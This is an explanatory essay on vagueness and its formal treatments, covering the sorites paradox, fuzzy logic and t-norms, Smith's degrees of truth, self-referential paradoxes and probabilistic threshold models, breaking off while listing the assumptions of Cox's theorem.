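# Fuzzy logic, supervaluation and vagueness in representing AI concepts and goals

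## Vagueness, and how it differs from not knowing

Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary between what a word applies to and what it does not. "Warm", "tall", "child" and "harmful" are vague, while "prime number" is not. Philosophers have argued about vagueness on and off since the fourth century BC, and engineers meet it whenever they have to turn an ordinary word into something a machine can act on. Suppose a homeowner tells a heating system to "keep the house comfortably warm without using much power", and the system logs every room's temperature and all the electricity it uses throughout the winter. On most days, the log is enough to tell whether the system did as it was told. The house was plainly warm in October, and plainly not on the January morning when the heating failed. But suppose that one afternoon the living room was cool enough for one guest to put on a jumper while another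 was comfortable in shirtsleeves, and power use was somewhat higher than usual. We still could not tell from the log whether the system had carried out the instruction, even though no reading is missing. A more precise thermometer would not help, because the temperature is already known.

That afternoon is a borderline case of "comfortably warm" because the words neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. A word is vague if it has borderline cases. The condition about knowing the facts is needed because many cases seem borderline only until somebody measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She can work out his body mass index, and if that leaves him near the line, she can use a weight-for-height chart. So far he is borderline only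 relative to a given test. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible inquiry would settle the question, which suggests that the problem lies in the word "obese" rather than in her instruments. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had this second kind of case in mind when he defined "vague" for a dictionary in 1902. He attributed the uncertainty to the fact that "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not to the listener's ignorance.

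Some borderline cases don't lie along a scale such as weight or temperature. If someone cuts off one head of a two-headed man, it is unclear whether that counts as decapitation, and no measurement would settle it. "Harmful" is vague in both ways, since harm comes in amounts and it is also unclear which sorts of thing count as harm.

The category of borderline cases has no sharp boundary either. Twilight, for example, lies between day and night, and it is as hard to say when twilight begins as when night does. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Sorting temperatures into "warm", "not warm" and "borderline" therefore doesn't fix the heating system, because it replaces one suspiciously sharp line with two. Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, and point out that speakers don't normally discuss borderline borderline cases. Philosophers who accept it reply that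 people also avoid saying "know that they know that they know", which is confusing but meaningful.

### Ambiguity, generality, context and ignorance

People use "vague" loosely for several other troubles with words. The remedies differ, which makes them fairly easy to tell apart.

An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. "Child" can mean someone's offspring of any age, or it can mean a young person. A speaker can remove the ambiguity by explaining that she meant a young person, and she is still using the word in an ordinary sense. That sense is still vague, because nothing marks the day on which a young person stops being a child, and she can't remove the vagueness by explaining what she meant. She can announce that "child" on her form means anyone under eighteen, but she is then giving the word a new use rather than reporting what it already meant.

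Generality is a lack of detail. "A child rang the bell" leaves open whether the child was a boy or a girl, and the speaker can settle this by saying more. A general term doesn't have to be vague. For example, "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases.

Words like "tall" also depend on context. A man who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player, so "tall" needs a comparison class. Specifying one does not remove all the vagueness, because "tall for a jockey" still has borderline cases, as does "warm for a bedroom in winter".

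Finally, a homeowner whose thermometer has broken is ignorant of the temperature, and a new thermometer fixes that. But if the temperature is borderline, she can't use any instrument to find out whether it is comfortably warm. Philosophers called epistemicists deny that this contrast goes very deep. They hold that "warm" has an exact boundary, fixed by the community's whole pattern of use in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. On their view, vagueness is a kind of ignorance about where a word's boundary lies. Because that ignorance remains even when every fact about the house is known, epistemicists need to distinguish the two kinds of not knowing as much as anyone else does.

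### The sorites paradox

An ancient argument, the sorites paradox, makes it difficult to ignore borderline cases and consider only the clear ones. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and it is named after *soros*, the Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses ages instead of grains.

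1. A one-day-old human being is a child.
2. If a human being is a child at *n* days old, that human being is also a child at *n* + 1 days old.
3. Therefore a 36,500-day-old human being is a child.

Two premises seem to show that someone 36,500 days old, or about a hundred years, is a child: a one-day-old is a child, and anyone who is a child on one day is still a child the next. The conclusion follows by applying modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", infer "B") 36,499 times. The first premise is plain fact. The second rests on what the philosopher Crispin Wright called tolerance, the idea that a day is too small a difference to decide whether "child" applies. The argument also runs backwards, from the truth that a centenarian is not a child to the conclusion that a newborn is not one either. Anyone can build a similar argument from a series of cases that differ in tiny steps, with a word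 that clearly applies at one end and clearly doesn't at the other.

The second premise looks false, and the logician George Boolos noticed that there is a case against it quite apart from the paradox. Along with thousands of harmless conditionals, it implies that if a one-day-old is a child then so is a 36,500-day-old. But in classical logic, denying the premise means asserting that for some number *n*, a human being is a child at *n* days old and no longer a child a day later. This gives "child" a sharp boundary, which it seemed not to have.

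The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) groups responses to the paradox into four strategies: denying that logic applies to vague words, rejecting a premise, rejecting the reasoning, or accepting the absurd result.

| Response | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Ideal-language view (Gottlob Frege, Bertrand Russell) | The application of logic to vague words |
| Epistemicism | Premise 2: there is a last day of childhood, and nobody can find out which |
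| Degrees of belief about meaning | Premise 2 as a whole: each single step is almost certain, the full run of steps is not |
| Supervaluation | Premise 2: it fails wherever one draws the line, though no particular step is false |
| Degrees of truth | The full truth of some steps or, on another definition of validity, the long chain of reasoning |
| Contextualism | Premise 2 as a general claim: each step holds when someone considers it, but the context shifts along the way |
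| Paraconsistent logic | Modus ponens, because borderline sentences can be both true and false |
| Nihilism (Peter Unger, for a time) | Premise 1: strictly speaking, there are no children |

According to most of these responses, the problem lies in premise 2. They differ on what is wrong with it, largely because they differ on three principles that classical logic does not separate.

### Bivalence, excluded middle and truth-functionality

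Bivalence is the principle that every sentence is either true or false. Excluded middle is the law that every sentence of the form "A or not A" is true. It is possible to keep excluded middle and drop bivalence. Suppose the homeowner has never decided where "comfortably warm" begins. Wherever she might sensibly put the line, today's temperature would fall on one side of it or the other, so "the house is comfortably warm or it is not" is true. But since she has not put the line anywhere, arguably neither half of that sentence is true. Under supervaluation, the whole sentence is true but neither half is. Critics find it very odd to accept an "or" sentence while accepting neither half.

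A logic is truth-functional if the truth value of a compound sentence depends only on the truth values of its parts. In classical logic, "the house is warm and the bill is low" is true if both parts are true, and false otherwise, regardless of whether the heating caused the bill. Fuzzy logic, the logic of degrees of truth, is normally truth-functional too, but it gives up bivalence.

Probability keeps bivalence but cannot be truth-functional. For a fair coin, "it will land heads" and "it will land tails" each have probability 0.5, and the probability that it will land heads and tails is 0. If "it will land heads" is instead joined to itself, the two parts again have probability 0.5 each, but the compound has probability 0.5. No rule for "and" that uses only the probabilities of the parts can give both results. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, treat this as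 the main difference between the two formalisms, though they add that degrees of truth permit but do not require a truth-functional treatment. "Not" does have such a rule in probability, since the probability of "not A" is always 1 minus the probability of "A".

### Half true and half sure

Fuzzy logic and probability theory are easy to confuse because both use numbers from 0 to 1. If an open bottle is half full, someone who works with degrees of truth gives "the bottle is full" the value 0.5. There is nothing left to find out, and whoever pours from the bottle gets half a bottle. If a sealed, opaque bottle comes from a crate in which half the bottles are full and the other half are empty, "the bottle is full" is either true or false, and 0.5 measures the confidence of a person who has not looked. Opening the bottle changes that number to 1 or 0, and whoever pours from it gets a full bottle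 or nothing.

The example slightly overstates the case for degrees of truth. Many speakers would say that "full" is false of a half-full bottle, because "full" has a natural end point. "Warm" has no such end point, so a value of 0.5 for a tepid room is easier to accept. Dubois (2011), in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, concedes that the number of truth values is a matter of convention, but adds that lack of knowledge is not.

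*Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2016) offers a test for distinguishing vagueness from not knowing. A listener who learns that Ethel is borderline short can infer that Ethel's height is in a middle range, but can infer nothing about it from learning that it is unknown whether Ethel is short.

Treating "unknown" as a third truth value, midway between true and false, leads to mistakes. The usual three-valued table for "or" gives the middle value whenever both halves have the middle value. The table therefore makes "the sealed bottle is full or it is not" unknown, although we can tell that it is true without breaking the seal. Dubois found this error in work on databases with missing entries.

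A statement can be both uncertain and vague. Straccia (2018), *An Introduction to Fuzzy & Annotated Semantic Web Languages*, gives the example "there will be heavy rain tomorrow", where the weather is uncertain and "heavy" is vague. Straccia combines the two by multiplying the statement's degree of truth in each possible state of the weather by the probability of that state, then adding the results to get an "expected truth". Suppose a dry day and rain that is heavy to degree 0.5 are equally likely. The expected truth is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A one-in-four chance of definitely heavy rain, with a dry day otherwise, also gives 0.25. Expected truth alone therefore can't distinguish the two forecasts, and someone deciding whether to put out sandbags would want to know which one applied.

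None of this proves that borderline cases call for degrees of truth. In one respect, learning that a case is borderline is just like getting evidence. A passenger who believes that a ferry is seaworthy, and then hears that it is a borderline case of "seaworthy", ought to become less confident, as one would expect if vagueness were a sort of uncertainty. But the philosopher Hartry Field holds that nobody could rationally worry about having crossed the line into old age a moment ago. If there were a hidden line, that worry should make sense.

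Logicians, AI researchers and people who write rules have all had reason to care about the difference. Frege and Russell regarded vagueness as a defect that a logical language should not have, but later logicians wanted logic to cover ordinary speech and built new logics for vague words. In AI, *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces a long quarrel over fuzzy logic to a confusion between degrees of belief and degrees of truth. Dubois, Godo and Prade (2014), in *Weighted Logics for Artificial Intelligence*, blame the same confusion in part for a "long tradition of mutual distrust" between the two fields. The difference has the most practical importance for people who write rules, because somebody has to apply them. One set of weather definitions that Straccia quotes counts 7.6 millimetres of rain an hour as moderate and 7.7 as heavy. This rule is easy to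 apply, but nobody standing in the rain would notice a difference of a tenth of a millimetre. Lawmakers often leave the vague word in place instead. A judge who has to decide whether a borderline case is drunk driving cannot reply that the question has no answer, and more evidence about the driver will not help. The legal philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson suggests that the judge can still do better than a layman on a different question, whether the case should count as drunk driving given what the legislature was trying to achieve.

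## Degrees of truth: how fuzzy logic treats a vague word

A sharp cut-off between "moderate" and "heavy" rain makes "the rain is heavy" switch from false to true at a point where nobody can feel a difference in the rain. People who believe in degrees of truth think that every two-valued treatment of a vague word has such a jump somewhere, even if nobody can say where. They instead let a sentence's truth change as gradually as the thing it describes. If a living room cools from 20 °C to 16 °C over an evening, "the living room is comfortably warm" starts out true, becomes steadily less true, and ends up false.

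The philosopher Patrick Grim, in *A Fuzzy Fairly Happy Face*, makes the same point about height. Children start off very short and some end up tall, without any sudden switch along the way. Grim applies this account only to continuous phenomena, not to vagueness in general. That seems wise, because it is hard to say what a degree of 0.5 would measure in the case of the two-headed man who has lost one head.

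Logicians developed much of the mathematics of fuzzy logic decades before engineers used it. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz published a logic with three truth values in 1920, and in 1930 he and Alfred Tarski published a version whose truth values are all the real numbers from 0 to 1. Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. In 1998 the Czech logician Petr Hájek published a monograph that turned the subject into a branch of mathematical logic, with axioms, proof systems and completeness theorems. *Fuzzy Logic*, by Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera, distinguishes this narrow sense of "fuzzy logic" from the wide sense, in which engineers use the term for almost any systematic handling of degrees, including fuzzy controllers.

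### From a membership function to a logic

An ordinary set either contains an object or does not. A fuzzy set contains each object to some degree from 0 to 1, and its membership function is the rule that gives the degree. Here is one for "comfortably warm", where *t* is the temperature in degrees Celsius:

- μ(*t*) = 0 if *t* is 16 or less
- μ(*t*) = (*t* − 16)/4 if *t* is between 16 and 20
- μ(*t*) = 1 if *t* is 20 or more

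A room at 18.8 °C belongs to the set to degree 2.8/4 = 0.7, and fuzzy logic uses that number as the degree of truth of "the room is comfortably warm". The mathematics doesn't determine the numbers 16 and 20 or the straight line between them, and someone who feels the cold would draw a different curve.

Suppose a second membership function makes "power use is low" true to degree 0.6 on the same day. Under the usual rules for compounds, "not A" gets 1 minus the degree of A, "A or B" gets the larger of the two degrees, and "A and B" gets the smaller. So "the room is not comfortably warm" is true to degree 0.3, and "the room is comfortably warm and power use is low" is true to degree 0.6. If every degree is 0 or 1, these rules agree with classical logic.

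The minimum is one reasonable rule for "and", but logicians accept any rule that meets a few conditions, and call it a t-norm. The order and grouping of the parts must not matter, raising the degree of one part must never lower the result, and adding a fully true part must leave the degree unchanged. Each of the three main t-norms has its own rule for "if A then B", given here for an A of degree *x* and a B of degree *y*.

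| T-norm | "A and B" | "If A then B" | 0.7 and 0.6 | If 0.7 then 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(*x*, *y*) | 1 if *x* ≤ *y*, otherwise *y* | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Product | *xy* | 1 if *x* ≤ *y*, otherwise *y*/*x* | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) | min(1, 1 − *x* + *y*) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The same definition produces all three "if" rules. The degree of "if A then B" is the largest number that, when the t-norm combines it with the degree of A, gives no more than the degree of B. This ensures that inferring B from A and the conditional never gives B a higher degree than it has. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, for example, "if the room is comfortably warm, then power use is low" gets 0.9, and combining that with 0.7 gives 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6, the degree of "power use is low". The converse, "if power use is low, then the room is comfortably warm", is fully true under all three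 rules because its second part has a higher degree (0.7) than its first (0.6).

Textbooks concentrate on these three because every other continuous t-norm can be built from pieces of them. They differ in how they treat a repeated premise. If "the room is comfortably warm" has degree 0.7, then "the room is comfortably warm and the room is comfortably warm" has degree 0.7 under the minimum, 0.49 under the product and 0.4 under Łukasiewicz. Lowering the degree with each use makes sense for a long argument that relies on a slightly false premise at every step. Cintula and colleagues describe systems with two kinds of "and", the minimum for ordinary conjunction and a stronger one for counting how often an argument uses a premise.

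Logicians often define "not A" as "if A, then something wholly false". If A is true to degree *x*, this gives "not A" the expected degree of 1 − *x* under Łukasiewicz. Under the minimum and the product, it gives 0 whenever A is even slightly true, so if a room is warm to degree 0.01, "not warm" is true of it to degree 0. Getting 1 − *x* in those systems requires a separate connective.

One interpretation of a degree of truth treats it as a share of votes. Suppose seven guests out of ten accept that the room is comfortably warm, and six out of ten accept that power use is low. Those shares alone don't determine how many guests accept both claims. It could be as few as three, the value given by the Łukasiewicz rule, or as many as six, the value given by the minimum rule. But if the guests differ only in how sceptical they are, everyone who accepts the less popular claim also accepts the other,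 so six accept both, which matches the minimum rule.

Robin Giles gave a different answer for Łukasiewicz logic in 1974, using a betting game. Each simple sentence is tied to an experiment whose result can vary, such as asking a guest picked at random. A player who asserts the sentence pays the other player a dollar if the experiment fails. Suppose asserting "the room is comfortably warm" costs 30 cents on average, and asserting "power use is low" costs 40. A player who asserts "if the room is comfortably warm, then power use is low" has to assert the second half only if the opponent asserts the first. The opponent will do so, because the exchange costs the opponent 30 cents on average and the player 40. The player's expected net loss is 10 cents, and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the Łukasiewicz value. With the converse conditional, the opponent would lose on average by asserting the first half and so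 doesn't, which gives the player an expected loss of zero and the conditional a degree of 1.

Both accounts justify particular rules and show that the connectives are not arbitrary. But both start from how often people would say yes, as would someone who prefers probabilities. Critics also doubt that any rule of this kind can be right for pairs such as "red" and "pink", which exclude each other even in borderline cases.

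### The sorites, a hundredth at a time

If a room cools from 20 °C to 16 °C in 100 steps of 0.04 °C, the sorites argument needs 100 conditionals of the form "if a room at this temperature is comfortably warm, so is a room 0.04 °C cooler". On the membership function above, each step lowers the degree of "comfortably warm" by 0.01, so under the Łukasiewicz rule each conditional is true to degree 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Fuzzy logic gives an "every" sentence the degree of its least true instance (more exactly, the greatest lower bound of its instances' degrees), so the general premise that cooling a comfortably warm room by 0.04 °C always leaves it comfortably warm is also true to degree 0.99. A defender of degrees can say that people find this premise so hard to reject because it is very nearly true.

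Hájek and colleagues use a graded form of modus ponens to work out what follows from nearly true premises. If A is true to at least degree *r*, and "if A then B" is true to at least degree *s*, then B is true to at least degree max(0, *r* + *s* − 1). The cooling room shows how this rule works.

1. At 20 °C the room is comfortably warm to degree 1.
2. After one step, the guaranteed degree is 1 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.99.
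3. After two steps, it is 0.99 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.98.
4. After 50 steps, at 18 °C, it is 0.5.
5. After 100 steps, at 16 °C, it is 0.

A lower bound of 0 guarantees nothing, so the argument gives no reason to call a room at 16 °C comfortably warm, even though every premise is almost true and no step contains a mistake. No other derivation from the same premises could give a better bound, because the membership function makes all of them true to the stated degrees and still gives 0 at 16 °C.

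Whether the sorites argument is *valid* depends on the definition of validity. Hájek's standard definition requires only that the conclusion be fully true whenever all the premises are. The sorites is valid by this definition, and its flaw is a premise that is true only to degree 0.99. If validity instead requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise, then modus ponens itself is invalid, because a premise of degree 0.5 and a conditional of degree 0.99 lead to a conclusion of degree 0.49.

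This neat result depends largely on Łukasiewicz's rules. Under the product, 100 conditionals of degree 0.99 guarantee the conclusion a degree of 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, and the guarantee never reaches 0 however long the series. Under the minimum, the guarantee stays at 0.99 and the paradox returns. Someone who uses the minimum therefore has to deny that every step is nearly true. The conditional that goes with the minimum allows this, since it gives a step from 0.51 to 0.50 the degree of its second half, which is only 0.5. That blocks the argument but no longer explains why the step seemed so plausible.

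### Vagueness as closeness in respect of truth

A logic that can handle the sorites might still be unnecessary. In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, the philosopher Nicholas Smith (2008) tried to show that vague words require degrees, starting from a definition of vagueness. According to Smith, "heavy" is vague and "weighs over 20 kilograms" is not, because only "heavy" satisfies a principle he calls closeness: if two things are very similar in the respects that matter for a word, then applying the word to each gives two sentences that are very similar in respect of truth. A gram can turn "weighs over 20 kilograms" from false to true, but it can't do the same to "heavy". In *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*, Weatherson (2004) points out that Smith never defines the relevant respects precisely, but grants that the idea is clear enough. For "tall", the only relevant respect is height.

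Closeness is weaker than tolerance, the principle behind the second premise of the sorites. Closeness lets a tiny change in temperature change how true "comfortably warm" is, provided the change in truth is also tiny, and tiny changes can add up. The two principles are easy to confuse because sentences that are almost equally true are interchangeable for most everyday purposes.

The argument for degrees of truth starts with the 101 temperatures from 20 °C down to 16 °C. "Comfortably warm" is true of the first and false of the last, and each neighbouring pair is very similar in temperature. If there are only two truth values, some neighbouring pair must have opposite ones, so two sentences about very similar temperatures differ in truth as much as sentences can. Smith calls this sudden change a jolt. Avoiding it requires truth values in between, and the temperatures that receive them are the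 borderline cases. Epistemicism has a jolt at its boundary, even though nobody can find where that boundary is.

Smith writes, "I do not know exactly how many degrees of truth we need", but rules out three, because truth and falsity are too far apart for any single value to be very close to both. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth*. If the third value means "both true and false", it shares something with each of its neighbours, much as grey, taken as the whole range of greys, borders on both white and black. They also consider a statistical reading, on which the middle value covers every case where speakers may answer either way. Most people on most occasions then give the same answer for the last clearly warm temperature and the first mixed one, so there is no abrupt change between them.

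Cobreros and colleagues concede that this works only if the middle value is an overlap. A third value meaning "indeterminate" would require a new answer at a definite point, and the jolt would return. Their reply weakens the argument for a continuum, because it avoids jolts with only three values. But on the statistical reading, the cases in the middle still differ in how often people say yes, which the three values leave out. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether these differences belong in a theory of truth or in a survey of speakers.

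Smith also wants to keep classical logic, which fuzzy logicians usually give up. In an ordinary fuzzy system, "A or not A" is not a law, because when A is true to degree 0.5, "not A" and the whole sentence are also true only to degree 0.5. Smith changes the definition of validity so that an argument is valid if, whenever its premises are all true to a degree above 0.5, its conclusion is true to at least degree 0.5. "A or not A" is always true to at least degree 0.5, so it counts as a logical truth. Every classically valid argument in the standard language is also valid under this definition.

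Smith's account has a drawback in the sorites. Unlike Łukasiewicz, Smith reads "if A then B" as "not A, or B", whose degree is the larger of the degrees of "not A" and "B". The step from 0.50 to 0.49 in the cooling room then has degree max(0.50, 0.49) = 0.50. So on Smith's account some steps are only half true, and he can appeal only to closeness to explain why people accept them.

Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of the book, raises a more awkward problem. Smith holds that confidence in a sentence ought to match its expected degree of truth. Someone who knows that A is exactly half true should then be 0.5 confident in both "A or not A" and "A and not A". But Smith's logic classes the first as a logical truth and the second as a contradiction, and we normally think we should accept logical truths entirely and reject contradictions. Smith can avoid inconsistency only by denying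 that his logic guides confidence in this way. Williams finds the theory stable and attractive on the whole, but still can't believe that an explicit contradiction deserves any confidence.

### Sentences about their own truth

A different argument for degrees of truth comes from the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Tarski proved that a classical language rich enough for arithmetic cannot, without contradiction, contain a predicate that applies to exactly its own true sentences. The usual remedy is a hierarchy of languages, in which people can discuss the truth of one language's sentences only in a language above it. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants to use a single language both to think and to ask whether their own beliefs are true.

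Adding one middle truth value lets the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", be half true, but "this sentence is either false or half true" is still paradoxical. If it is false or half true, it is wholly true, and if it is wholly true, it is false.

If a sentence can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, the liar's degree *v* must satisfy *v* = 1 − *v*, so *v* = 1/2. More generally, for any sentence about its own truth, let *f*(*v*) be the degree it would have if its degree were *v*. A consistent value is one where *f*(*v*) = *v*. If *f* is continuous, such a value must exist, because *f*(*v*) − *v* cannot be negative at *v* = 0 or positive at *v* = 1, so it must be 0 for some *v* from 0 to 1. *Deleting paradoxes with fuzzy logic*, a forum post by a writer who signs as Warrigal, states the theorem for any number of sentences that refer to one another, even infinitely many. They have a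 consistent assignment of degrees if each sentence's degree varies continuously with the others.

This approach requires degrees of truth to vary continuously. "This sentence's degree of truth is less than 0.5" has no consistent value, because its degree would jump from 1 to 0 at 0.5. Warrigal bans such sentences but allows "This sentence's degree of truth is significantly less than 0.5". Let *v* be that sentence's degree of truth, and suppose "*v* is significantly less than 0.5" goes evenly from completely false to completely true as *v* falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The consistent value of *v* is then 5/11, or about 0.45.

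The ban also removes "absolutely true", meaning true to degree 1. The closest substitute is a predicate such as "definitely true", whose value falls off steeply below 1. One version gives "A is definitely true" the degree max(0, 2*v* − 1), where *v* is the degree of A. The liar sentence "This sentence is not definitely true" then has the value 2/3. With "definitely definitely true" the value is 4/5, and each further "definitely" brings it closer to 1.

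The problem returns if the language can talk about all the "definitelys" at once. A sentence of degree 0.99 drops to 0.98 with one "definitely", then to 0.96, 0.92, 0.84, 0.68 and 0.36, and to 0 with the seventh. Any degree below 1 eventually drops to 0, so "true however many times one says definitely" amounts to "absolutely true" and brings back the forbidden jump between degree 1 and everything below it. Hartry Field built a considerably more complicated logic on similar lines to cope with such iterations. He thinks that truth is itself a vague notion and that the liar paradox and the borderline bald man are closely related problems. On his view, the numbers are a model that shows which inferences are safe, not a literal description of what makes sentences true. This lets him answer the complaint that the theorist has just referred to degree 1 while telling everyone else that they can't.

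One may reasonably reply that English contains the phrase "absolutely true" and that nobody can ban it. One may also question how much the consistent values are worth, since Warrigal grants, in answer to a commenter, that giving every sentence the value 1/2 is always consistent if the sentences refer only to one another and the connectives are the usual three. The self-reference argument gives designers of formal languages a good reason to consider a continuum of values. It gives much less support to the claim that a room at 18.8 °C is comfortably warm to degree 0.7, unless one already agrees with Field that truth is vague.

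### Why 0.61 and not 0.62?

The oldest objection to degrees of truth is that they are too precise for vague words. They are meant to avoid drawing one arbitrary line through the temperatures, but they appear to introduce infinitely many. Susan Haack used the phrase "artificial precision" in 1979. Rosanna Keefe later asked what could settle that a coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. Smith, who accepts degrees of truth, agrees that nothing seems to determine whether "Bob is bald" is true to degree 0.61 or 0.62.

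Hájek replied that fuzzy logic studies which inferences are sound, and is not a technique for assigning degrees to particular sentences. *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness* (Marra 2013) supports this reply up to a point. In Łukasiewicz logic, a formula is a law if it has degree 1 whatever degrees its simple parts have. Finding the laws therefore doesn't require deciding how bald anyone is, and Haack was wrong to suppose that the logic alone commits its users to particular numbers. Users take on that commitment when they add an assumption about what a word means, such as "'Bob is bald' is true to degree 0.61". Marra accepts that any theory of vagueness based on such numbers must still answer Haack's objection.

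Perhaps only the order of the degrees matters. We can be fairly sure that a room at 19 °C is more comfortably warm than one at 18 °C without knowing how much more. Gödel logic, which is based on the minimum, suits this view because the truth of a compound depends only on how the degrees of its parts are ordered. If we square every degree, so that A falls from 0.7 to 0.49 and B from 0.6 to 0.36, the order stays the same and "A and B" falls from 0.6 to 0.36, just as B does. In Łukasiewicz logic, the same change takes "A and B" from 0.3 to 0.

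Keeping only the order of the degrees preserves the idea that some sentences are truer than others, but loses most of what made that idea useful against the sorites paradox. The solution relied on each step lowering the degree of truth by 0.01, and an ordering has no such amounts. Smith's closeness principle has the same problem, because an ordering ranks one sentence above another but doesn't show whether they are close in truth.

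Smith's answer keeps the distances between degrees but gives up the single correct assignment. According to Smith's "fuzzy plurivaluationism", the use of a word rules out many membership functions without narrowing them to one. Some of the remaining fuzzy interpretations put "Bob is bald" at 0.61 and others at 0.62, and there is no fact about which is right. Compound statements can also have a range of degrees. If "comfortably warm" may have any degree from 0.6 to 0.8, and "power use is low" has 0.6, then the Łukasiewicz "and" gives anything from 0.2 to 0.4, although the minimum gives 0.6 throughout. This is a good answer to Keefe's question, but it raises the question of why each interpretation should still be fuzzy once many are allowed. Smith would say that every sharp interpretation still has an abrupt jump between true and false.

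Higher-order vagueness is a harder problem. The membership function for "comfortably warm" has a corner at 20 °C, the coolest temperature at which the term fully applies, but "fully applies" should no more have a sharp boundary than "applies" does. Smith replies that crossing the corner only lowers the degree from 1 to about 0.99, and that different membership functions in the cloud put the corner in different places. The cloud's own boundary might seem to raise the same problem, since some membership functions look like borderline cases of "acceptable". Smith denies that "acceptable interpretation" is vague. It may pick out different interpretations on different ways of understanding it, but Smith calls this cloudiness, and a term can be cloudy without satisfying closeness.

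Smith needs the distinction to rebut a charge of doublethink, that fuzzy theorists give up classical reasoning for vague language and then use it to state their own theory. Williams doubts that the distinction is enough. The defence might work if the theory consisted only of mathematical models and one technical word, "acceptable". But when linguists state what words in a natural language mean, they mostly use ordinary vocabulary, which is vague.

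## Degrees of belief: treating vagueness as uncertainty about meaning

Treating vagueness as a kind of uncertainty avoids the charge of doublethink that fuzzy theorists face. On this approach, "the room is comfortably warm" is either true or false, and classical logic applies to it without exception. A number between 0 and 1 measures how confident a person is that the sentence is true, given that she doesn't know exactly what "comfortably warm" covers. Another advantage is that people already need probabilities for tomorrow's weather and for thermometers that may be faulty, so if probabilities can also handle borderline cases, nobody has to learn a second set of rules.

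### A line in an unknown place

Suppose "comfortably warm" applies from some threshold temperature upwards. We are sure the threshold lies between 16 °C and 20 °C, and we think every value in that range is equally likely. The probability that a room at *t* degrees is comfortably warm is then the probability that the threshold is no higher than *t*, which is (*t* − 16)/4. For a room at 18.8 °C, this is 0.7. Fuzzy logic assigns the same number as the degree of truth of "the room is comfortably warm", so the two approaches can give identical values for single words.

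The two approaches differ on compound sentences. Wherever the threshold is, the room is on one side of it, so "the room is comfortably warm or it is not" has probability 1, not 0.7. If a second room is at 18 °C, the probability that the warmer room is comfortably warm and the cooler one isn't is 0.2, the chance that the threshold lies between their temperatures. The probability of the reverse is 0, as it should be.

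The model also handles the sorites paradox. In the cooling room, each of the 100 steps has a 0.01 chance of crossing the threshold, so each premise of the form "if the room was comfortably warm before this step, it still is" has probability 0.99. But the threshold is certain to fall at one of the steps, so the probability that all 100 premises are true is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0. We find each premise hard to doubt because it is very probably true, but we are still right to reject the claim that all of them are true.

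Probability is especially useful to a listener who doesn't know the facts. Suppose a witness tells the police that a robber was short. Before hearing this, the police gave probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to heights of 160, 170 and 180 cm, and they think a witness would call men of those heights short with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, multiplies the two probabilities for each height to get 0.225, 0.15 and 0, then divides each result by their total, which gives new probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The rules of fuzzy logic for "and", "or" and "not" have no counterpart to this step, and Zadeh built a separate theory of possibility to supply one.

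In the 1980s, advantages like these convinced some researchers that AI needed no other way to handle uncertainty. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, dismissed the many rival schemes as unnecessary and declared that "probability is all that is needed". He thought fuzzy methods were popular because many people understood probabilities only as frequencies, and it makes little sense to ask how frequently a particular woman of 31 is young. According to Cheeseman (1985), in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, fuzzy methods filled the gap left by this narrow view and became redundant once people understood probabilities as degrees of belief. He added that where the two sets of rules differ, probability requires fewer assumptions. The probabilities of two claims usually allow a range of values for the probability that both are true, and the minimum rule always picks the highest value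 in that range.

The statistician Dennis Lindley (1987) turned the claim into a challenge in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, maintaining that probability could do anything the alternatives could do, and do it better. Zadeh (1985) had already offered a test case in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*. He asked how a probabilist would represent "it is very likely that Mary is young", and how to work out from it the likelihood that Mary is not very young.

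A threshold model can give an answer. Suppose the listener takes "very likely" to mean a probability of about 0.9. Suppose also that, given her beliefs about Mary's age and about where people draw the lines for "young" and "very young", Mary is very young in two thirds of the cases in which she is young. Then the probability that Mary is very young is about 0.6, and the probability that she isn't is about 0.4. Zadeh's sentence doesn't supply the figure of two thirds, but it doesn't supply membership functions for "young" and "likely" either, so in this example both approaches have to add numbers. The better objection to Lindley and Cheeseman is that they took for granted that a borderline case involves uncertainty. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 2013), a partial reply to Cheeseman, argued that AI needed new theories above all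 for vagueness.

### What Cox's theorem assumes

The best-known mathematical argument that probability is enough comes from the physicist Richard Cox, who in 1946 asked what properties any sensible measure of plausibility must have. His theorem rests on four main assumptions.

1. The plausibility of a statement, given some evidence, is a single real number.
2. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
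3. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and on the plausibility of B supposing that A is true.
4. Statements that are equivalent in classical logic are equally plausible.

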